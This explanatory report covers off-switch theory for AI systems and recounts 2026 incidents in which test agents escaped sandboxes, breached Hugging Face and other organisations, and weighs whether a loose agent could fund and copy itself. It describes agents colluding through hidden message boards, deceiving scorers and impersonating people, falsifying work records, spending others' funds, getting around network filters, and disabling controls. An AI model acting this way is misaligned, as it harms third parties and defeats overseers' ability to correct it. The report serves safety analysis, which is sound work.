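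Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows her own interests will allow the action when it is worth 10 and stop it when it is worth −6, so waiting is worth the average of 10 and 0, or 5. The robot does better by its own standard if it keeps the switch working, because it is uncertain and the human's decision gives it useful information.

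Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for a human who always chooses correctly. They write Δ for the advantage of waiting over the better of the two alternatives:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The first term is the expected benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the expected harm it would risk by acting without asking. In the example they are 5 and 3, so Δ is 3. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

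The robot has less reason to wait for the human's decision if she makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is worth 3.4 in the example, which is still better than the 2 it gets by bypassing her. If she is wrong 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 1.8, and the robot does better to bypass her. A robot that is certain the action is good learns nothing from her decision, so even a 1% chance that she will press the switch by accident is a reason to disable the switch. The paper's example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

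When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the trade-off is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the human is discerning, and less when it is confident and expects her to overrule it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any distribution of the robot's beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that bell-curve beliefs and the original model of mistakes are usually unrealistic.

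*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a system may have reason to disable its off switch even when the human overseeing it is perfectly rational, if she cannot see everything the system sees. She may be about to stop a helpful action because she lacks a fact that the system has. Simple attempts to restore the system's incentive to defer to her can backfire.

The most important limitation for open networks, noted near the end of the original paper, is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U in the game. A robot with other sources, such as an agent that can consult the internet, may do better to disable its switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a condition for deference, separate from the robot's uncertainty and the human's good sense.

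A robot that has no idea what people want is useless to them, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that as uncertainty grows, usefulness falls more steeply for a robot with more actions to choose from.

*The Veto Variable* describes two other proposals for making a system accept shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that rewarding deference in training could make deference a stable habit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a shutdown command must take strict priority, so that no amount of success at other tasks could outweigh it. It also argues that a system must represent uncertainty to defer to people,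 whereas Thornley's agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective.

All these designs concern systems that someone can stop. On a network that no one can shut down, even if a robot would wait for a decision about whether to switch it off, nobody could enforce that decision. Its designer could program it to shut itself down on request, but stopping it would then depend entirely on the robot complying.

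Even a well-aligned system may need to be recalled. *The Off-Switch Game* points out in a footnote that a robot could know exactly what a human wants but lack some fact about the world that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. Bengio adds that nobody yet knows how to align a highly capable system sufficiently, and that its power could magnify a slight error. Qu and colleagues think alignment reduces the risk but is not a complete safeguard, because a long-running agent remains under economic pressure to test the limits. Alignment makes recall less likely to be necessary, but a developer who gives up recall has to get the alignment right on the first attempt.

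### Copies

Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with training it. Each copy works as well as the original and contains the same faults. If copies can run on machines that the first owner does not control, one bad release can spread to many machines, and stopping the original will not stop the copies. Bengio notes that the copies could also pool what they learn much faster than people can.

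Copying changes the earlier arithmetic more than any other assumption. If the harm doubles every period as copies spread, the 500 of harm in the first period becomes 256,000 in the tenth, and the expected value of the system without a switch falls from −2 to about −10,100. Even a one-in-5,000 chance of such a fault would cancel the expected benefit. With a switch that works after one period, the system's expected value is still 88.

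These figures depend on unlimited doubling, which is the least plausible part of the argument. Each running copy of a large model needs expensive hardware, so the number of stored copies is a poor guide to how many could be running.

How an agent divides its money also affects how easily people could stop its copies. Qu and colleagues compare several arrangements. If all the copies draw on one wallet that the developer set up, the developer can hinder them by withdrawing the funds, but there is no common fund to withdraw if each copy has its own wallet. In an intermediate design, each copy keeps its own wallet but pays the developer a share of its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that bring the developer an income to appear first. This is mildly encouraging, because the shared wallet at least leaves the developer with a means of control.

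Qu and colleagues argue that such agents could matter even if they were rare. They point out that early malware and networks of hijacked computers also began on the fringe and had lasting effects. Those cases show that a small number of self-spreading programs can matter, but they don't show that these agents will.

### Flaws that stay open

Outsiders can also make a system dangerous. Complex software is released with flaws that nobody has found yet, and people keep looking for them. The operator of an ordinary service can fix a flaw once it is known, but if nobody can change the system, anyone who learns of the flaw can exploit it for as long as the system runs.

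Outsiders have so far found many weaknesses in language models. Bengio recalls that people needed only a few months to get around ChatGPT's restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of much else in this debate, call training models to refuse misuse "extremely brittle" and doubt that anyone can fix this. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no access to the user's plan, which determines whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that many applications built on the same model share its weaknesses, just as Windows computers shared weaknesses when worms spread among them in the 2000s. Identical copies of one agent would share weaknesses too.

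An agent might repair itself. The most advanced agent that Qu and colleagues describe would monitor its own failures, test changes to its code and reverse those that made things worse. They acknowledge that this is still unreliable and that attempts at self-improvement can damage abilities that worked before. Self-repair also leaves the agent to decide what counts as a flaw, and an agent whose aim is revenue has no obvious reason to fix a weakness that harms only other people.

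There are remedies besides repairing the system, and the argument goes too far if it assumes otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the system. They argue that the best protection against fraudulent email is filters, safer browsers, secure operating systems and trained staff, rather than a restriction on who can write it. These defences work whether the sender is a person or an AI system, and they don't depend on anyone having permission to change the sender. They protect others from the agent's effects, but they don't protect against someone taking over the agent and its money.

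### What a test cannot cover

Even after very thorough testing, a system released irrevocably may still fail on an open network. Tests cover only the conditions that the testers thought to include, and the network contains strangers and other agents that adapt to the system, as well as services that will change after the testing ends.

Wiener saw an extreme version of this in nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine to fight such a war from real experience, because gathering enough experience would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques of war would change before anyone had finished. The machine would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning those games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the nation.

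People can also explain away a test's warning. The essay *Can we just pull the plug?* claims that when AI companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each case, such as the model's incompetence or the artificial test. Such reasons are sometimes correct, since a contrived test is weak evidence about ordinary use, but that weakness applies to reassuring results too.

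The argument from testing is not enough on its own, because it would also rule out medicines and aircraft. No trial covers every patient and no test flight covers every storm, yet people reasonably use both, partly because a regulator can withdraw a medicine and an airline can ground its planes. Incomplete testing is tolerable when someone can act on what the tests missed, so the argument from testing depends heavily on the argument about mistakes that nobody can correct.

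### Will society adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a "normal technology", comparable with electricity or the internet. They accept that it will probably keep getting more capable, but they deny that capability automatically brings power. They think organisations give a system more responsibility only as it proves reliable, which takes time. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question.

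They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm from any source. If this works well enough, recall matters much less. Suppose that people in the invented example adapt so quickly that the harm halves every period. The expected harm without a switch is then about 20 instead of 100, and the system is worth 78, not far below the 88 with a switch. So whether an irrevocable release is reckless depends largely on whether the harm would shrink or grow once it began.

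AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the assumptions behind this optimism, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is sufficient without alignment. In Knight First Amendment Institute's later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience over restrictions on what companies can release, but they themselves concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Society may therefore fail to adapt in time, even if it is able to.

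Their view also supports irrevocable release less than it may seem. The controls they recommend include monitoring that lets people intervene, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that make its actions reversible. Human intervention requires an owner, even if an automatic breaker could work without one. The gradual trust they describe also requires someone who can refuse to give a system more responsibility, and a network that anyone can join has no such person. In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) presented their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

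### Who holds the switch?

A final objection is that the power to recall AI systems is dangerous. If only a few companies or governments can shut these systems down, they can use AI for their own ends and turn it off for everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about this than about rogue machines. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few firms would weaken competition, create single points of failure and give only those firms' researchers the access that safety work requires.

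The off-switch game does not address this danger, because it assumes that the person holding the switch is the person the robot serves. When they are different people, the holder may switch the robot off because it is helping someone else. A robot that acts in its user's interest then has a reason to ignore the switch, and an outsider might well agree that it should.

This is a serious objection to putting one company or government in charge of every system, but a weaker reason for putting nobody in charge of a particular one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves would usually place control at the lowest possible level, with the people and organisations that use a system. No central authority could then switch off all AI, but someone nearby could still stop each running system.

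## What have AI systems done when they reached networks they were not meant to reach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time, but it did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. OpenAI, Anthropic and several independent testers have since disclosed other cases in which agents reached, or tried to reach, systems outside their tests.

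These cases are the best available evidence of what capable agents do on a network that nobody controls. The evidence is indirect, because in each case a person or company that knew what was happening could still stop the agents.

### The first signs, April to early July

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents. But all the sandboxes could reach the same internal service, which supplied software packages.

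In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the earliest sign to 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to this service, which was meant for downloading software. On 8 May, during a training run, another agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents it could not open. It tried to get internet access and failed. On 12 May, an agent left a note on the service asking others to upload a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board.

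By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet use. Some agents used strangers' Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, though OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the shared service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic overwhelmed the service late on 4 July.

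OpenAI's staff investigated the next day and found evidence of the takeover. They took the service offline, closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt the system. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

### The attack and its discovery

Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and they had a new message board by that evening. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls, which limit the outside addresses a sandbox may contact, stopped one agent, but it soon got around them. On 10 July, an agent obtained working login details for Hugging Face accounts and shared them with the other agents.

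The agents obtained confidential files from Hugging Face's live systems on the morning of 11 July and were running their own commands there by the afternoon. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private test data. On 13 July, they changed the code in a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service.

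Hugging Face locked the agents out that day. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that the company reported the attack to the police before knowing its source. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert about a separate break-in to OpenAI's own research systems finally led the company to the answer. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials in material the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and it confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. OpenAI stopped the test that day and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

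OpenAI's alert therefore came eight days after the first intrusion into Hugging Face and 22 days after the staff had decided to let the earlier run continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also accepts that some of the early signs could have led to a quicker response.

Booth calls the breach serious but says its immediate consequences were limited, and he notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Observers told him this was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

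### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Their main evidence was the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

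OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents took no part, but of those that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

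About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards.

The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

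OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to the test, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They held these answers back because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. The scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

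If Wijk and colleagues are right, the agents already had the answers and attacked another company in the hope of making their cheating look legitimate, so making the answers harder to steal would not have prevented the attack. The investigators' account is more convincing on this point because it rests on a close reading of the agents' messages, and because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

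At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data also showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own work, and about 7% succeeded in places. All the successful cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and whenever an agent gave its reasons, it was trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person.

### What they could not examine

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. This scope left out the first signs in spring, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response. The investigators did not examine whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not question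 the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their data covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to search and summarise it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not notice the model lying but could not rule it out, and they found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

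At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended them, but they still don't know what it was. By the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents a day later, the attack had already lost most of its force. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how far such a group would go uninterrupted.

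### Other cases from 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found three incidents of its own that summer. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that Claude models reached the public internet during security tests and got into the systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

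The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has provided one of the few figures for how often this happens. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the institute's agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. That is too often to dismiss as a freak event, but it does not show how often agents would do this in ordinary use, because the institute was testing their ability to break into systems.

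Before the Hugging Face attack, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The researchers who found the posts think the agents were doing a timed research task and were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. The agents used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI's staff found out about the posts, and they think the company probably caused the collapse in activity a day later. They could not see the agents' private reasoning, so their account of the agents' aims is partly guesswork.

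Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* reports that OpenAI's agents collected public information from the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, without any sign of a breach. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Transluce also found failed attempts to hack Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June, but was not confident that OpenAI's agents had made them. It did not report these attempts to the Canadian government until 28 September.

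By then, another escape had already happened at OpenAI. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and soon paused other work with its most capable models.

On 15 October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, all from June. Volný's *AI od OpenAI získala 147 tisíc řádků neveřejných dat a obešla zabezpečení*, a Czech news report, describes a model that had to answer five questions using a public research website. It got into the organisation's private databases, took 147,451 rows of data and changed a server's settings. It mentioned none of this when it gave its answers, which were wrong. Another model was looking for past numbers of hospital beds on a government statistics site. When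 the site refused it access, it obtained source code and sensitive login details. In a third case, a model got around internet restrictions to collect statistics.

In the fourth case, an agent spent someone else's cryptocurrency. A model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a blockchain application and needed to pay fees on an Ethereum test network. It had no money, so it searched 362 addresses until it found one with enough funds and used them without the owner's permission. The model considered whether it was entitled to do this and decided it was, because test money has no real value. That is true, and the harm was negligible. But an agent on a live blockchain would also need to pay fees, and if it took the funds in the same way, the owner would lose real money.

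Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. The model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

### Deceiving people

The Hugging Face agents mostly tried to deceive a machine. Later disclosures include agents that tried to deceive people.

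Associated Press reports that the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated computer network. When its first attempts failed, the model turned to GitHub, a real website where people share software. It invented several identities and used them to press a human maintainer to approve code that contained malware. On 23 October, Anthropic disclosed that its review had found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even by telling it that it was on the wrong path and that the developers were real. Anthropic added that its newer models are less likely to act this way.

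The most detailed case comes from October, when the research company Trajectory Labs tested agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It wanted to know whether they would break rules when given an impossible task, even with the model's built-in safeguards on. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, the company asked the agents for the official answers to non-existent problems supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The company repeatedly told them never to stop or give up.

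On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrators' login details and private test records. Epoch noticed and opened a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. Over three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, sometimes posing as real Epoch employees or as engineers and auditors, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered what was happening only when it read the transcripts, and it told Epoch the next morning.

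The two organisations moved the test to a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site. Trajectory Labs blocked them, but they got back in by other routes. The agents also set up a message board, as OpenAI's agents had done. Epoch agreed to further tests from 26 October in which the agents could use the internet, and the agents again sent tens of thousands of requests to its live systems. In the last round, Trajectory Labs put the agents in sealed sandboxes with a mock control that seemed to block their connection. The agents disabled the control in all three complete runs.

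GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish report, says that Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November and that Epoch had not independently confirmed which model was involved. According to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, a Chinese report, Trajectory Labs stressed that nobody had told the agents to break into a website or impersonate anyone. The company admitted that it had started the experiment without Epoch's consent and had relied too heavily on the model's own safeguards.

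### Faulty tests or misaligned agents?

Associated Press reports that critics of the industry attribute many of these incidents to poor security at the companies, while others fear that agents could break away and pursue aims of their own. Better sandboxes and tests should solve most of the problem if the critics are right, but would only postpone it if the others are. An agent that someone deliberately releases onto an open network would have no sandbox.

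There is strong evidence that faulty tests contributed. According to OpenAI's records, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that as many as 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved by the intended method. That is more than the 22% never solved in OpenAI's records, possibly because models solved some of these tasks in unintended ways.

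The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI switches off its usual protections in these tests to measure the most that a model can do. After the incident, it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products, and the agents' tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The experiment was preliminary and OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the size of the drop suggests that the same model can behave very differently depending on how people set it up.

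In Anthropic's three cases, the agents may have mistakenly believed that they were in a simulation. TechRadar distinguishes incidents in which models broke out of their isolation from those in which testers told the models they were in a simulation but left a route to the internet open. If an agent attacks a real company because its testers told it that it was in a simulation, its mistake is understandable, and the people who set up the test are mostly to blame.

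But a faulty test only explains why the Hugging Face agents got stuck. It doesn't explain why they responded by breaking into another company. They could have reported that the task was impossible. Their instructions clearly limited them to one method, and their own reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of bounds. OpenAI's June cases involved no such impossible task. The models had to answer questions or look up hospital statistics, and they got into private systems anyway. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when people told it that its targets were real, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation cannot fully explain that case.

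OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack misaligned behaviour, but describes it as an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The Trajectory Labs test of another company's model had much the same combination and produced a similar result. The combination may be rare in ordinary use, but its effects do not seem to be limited to OpenAI's models.

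The two explanations can both be true, because faulty tasks can teach a model to misbehave. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and it found that it had rewarded some cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice website, but the website had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. In one of the training runs used to produce the main model in the attack, this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

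The same thing happened with the message board. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an approved tool. Some also learned to pass messages in unapproved ways, and training reinforced the habit. A fault in the training set-up therefore became a tendency that the models carried into other tests, and repairing the sandbox would not remove that tendency.

The best way to tell the two explanations apart would be to give agents ordinary tasks that they can complete, with normal instructions and all the usual safeguards, and count how often they still break into other systems. None of the 2026 cases quite does this. The closest is a test by the Canadian AI company Cohere, which asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* reports that on 23 October the model instead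 tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the sandbox had no outside connection.

Cohere found this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 of its calls to the model. It could not tell whether the cause was a harmless leftover from training or a deliberate mechanism, though outside researchers thought a leftover was more likely. Some critics suggested that Cohere's method had encouraged the behaviour, which Cohere denies. Cohere also sells models that compete with Alibaba's. Its figure can hardly be compared with the UK institute's 8%, because Cohere counted single calls to a model and the institute counted whole test runs about hacking.

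### What the agents did not do

The Hugging Face agents never copied their weights, but they did run commands on a server that a stranger had rented, and used it to reach Hugging Face. The accounts of the later cases also describe agents looking for data, login details and internet access. None of them reports an agent trying to keep itself running after its owner had stopped it.

Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that the testing lab Irregular saw agents change the model they were running on without anyone telling them to. Switching models changes the agent itself but does not put it beyond its owner's reach.

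The other is the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Agents running on a different internal model came across material that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had left on the shared service, and used it to regain administrator access to it. Most of the earlier agents had stopped running a week before. The new agents then took control of part of OpenAI's cloud computing system and opened connections that may have exposed some of it to the internet.

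## Could a system that got loose keep itself running, and could people stop it?

The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 ran on machines that someone else paid for. An agent without a sponsor would have to earn money or steal processing power, and replace any machine it lost. Qu and colleagues reduce this to two conditions, which are part of a scale with four levels of independence. The agent's expected income must cover its operating costs, and new copies must appear faster than people take copies down.

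| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and machines that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the program or cancels the accounts |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn and spend enough money to cover its costs | The host shuts down the machine |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies on new machines and pass on its keys and memory | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear |
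| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own strategies, tools and code when something blocks it | As at level 3, but methods of removal may stop working |

An agent that fails the income condition may still meet the other one, because it could spread by running on stolen processors.

### Can an agent pay its own way?

Qu and colleagues write the income condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

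where R is the agent's income over a period such as a week. The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts.

Two figures in their paper suggest that a system paying for its own computing might have little money left over. A developer reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations. Running it continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 for all other expenses. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different systems. The income might also not last, since the platform that paid for the posts could change its rules or close the account.

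Agents have done badly at more demanding work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% for Manus, one of the leading agents when the index came out in 2025. That score predates all the models in the 2026 escapes, so it probably understates what current agents can do.

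Even an up-to-date score would not show whether an agent can support itself. An agent could fail at architecture and still earn enough from writing blog posts, or it could finish a project but spend more on it than the client pays. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark measures income and costs together. They also argue that an agent does not have to be profitable all the time or at many things. If the agent in the example earned the same $200 in half the hours, it would have $116 left instead of $32. This is a reasonable argument that self-funding is possible, but it doesn't show that any agent has managed it for long.

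### When copies appear faster than people remove them

Suppose that each copy of an agent makes 0.5 new copies a day, and that people remove copies at a rate of 0.4 a day for each one running. If there are N₀ copies at the start, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ · e^((0.5 − 0.4)t)

The number of copies doubles every ln 2 / 0.1 days, or about once a week. If people raise the removal rate to 0.6, the number halves about once a week, and 1,000 copies shrink to one in about ten weeks. People could therefore defeat such an agent without catching every copy at once, as long as they kept removing copies slightly faster than it added them.

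Acting early helps a great deal. Suppose that each copy produces new copies at random, at an average rate of 0.5 per day, and is removed at an average rate of 0.4 per day. A family that starts from one copy will die out 80% of the time (0.4 ÷ 0.5), because people may remove the first few copies before they multiply. A family that starts from ten will die out only 11% of the time. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's alert came eight days after the first intrusion. At the rate assumed here, one copy would become about 55 in eight days if nobody removed any.

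In practice, the rates of growth and removal would change over time. People would probably find the most exposed copies first, leaving the ones that are harder to remove. The copies would also compete with each other for customers and machines, which would slow their growth.

Low income also limits how fast an agent can copy itself if it pays for its own computing. Suppose that starting a new copy costs $168, enough to run the model for its first week. An agent that spent its whole weekly surplus of $32 on copying could start one new copy about every five weeks. That is about 0.03 copies a day, so people would only have to remove about 3% of the copies each day to stop the growth. To make 0.5 copies a day, each agent would need a surplus of $588 a week. An agent that steals processing power avoids this limit, but it gives the owners of the machines a reason to look for it.

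### What tests of replication have found

The UK AI Security Institute uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The system has to obtain a model's weights, get computing power, start the model there and keep its access. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

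The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines. The tasks were also simpler than what the models would face in the real world. The institute thought these models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing.

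Completing a sequence of steps is much harder than completing any one of them. If a system had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But an agent that could keep trying would not need a high success rate. Four attempts a day, each with a 13% chance, would produce about 0.5 copies a day, the rate in the earlier example. This assumes that failed attempts use few resources and alert nobody, which is doubtful when each attempt involves buying or breaking into a computer.

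The results are also fairly old. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) was published on 18 December 2025, seven months before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack had some of the relevant skills, but they never tried to copy their weights, so the attack shows little about whether they could have.

METR, which later helped to investigate that attack, studied "rogue replication" in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It thought they could earn money through fraud and obtain processors without legal standing. Finding no decisive barrier does not show that any existing system could overcome all the obstacles together.

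According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary of METR's analysis, METR gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for rogue replication and concentrated on general autonomy and the ability to adapt. That order makes sense if an agent needs those broader abilities before it can survive alone. Allen and colleagues, who study cryptocurrency and AI together, list unstoppable agents among the possible dangers but say it is an open research question which of these dangers are realistic.

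### Cutting off accounts, processors and money

The most direct way to stop a spreading agent is to take away something it needs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Robots and factories matter mainly for a system trying to do without people. Today's agents depend on people to build and repair their machines, so the practical targets are data centres, networks and electricity.

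A cloud company can close a copy's account within minutes and at almost no cost, but finding the copy is harder. Qu and colleagues suggest that hosts watch for unusual patterns of automated renting, make fully automated purchases more expensive, and check whether a customer is a person. These measures would also inconvenience the many honest customers who automate their purchases, and hosts may not want to lose their business.

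Qu and colleagues think central control could make such agents less common, but doubt it could prevent them altogether, because an agent can spread its copies over several companies and countries. This is hard to reconcile with their own condition for replication. If enough hosts cooperate to remove copies faster than new ones appear, the population shrinks until none are left. Somebody could then launch another agent, but it would start with few copies, when it is easiest to eliminate.

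The size of leading models makes them harder to hide. A model with 2 trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would need 2,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors has 640 gigabytes, so running one copy would take four servers. These servers are expensive and use a lot of electricity, and their owners usually know who is renting them.

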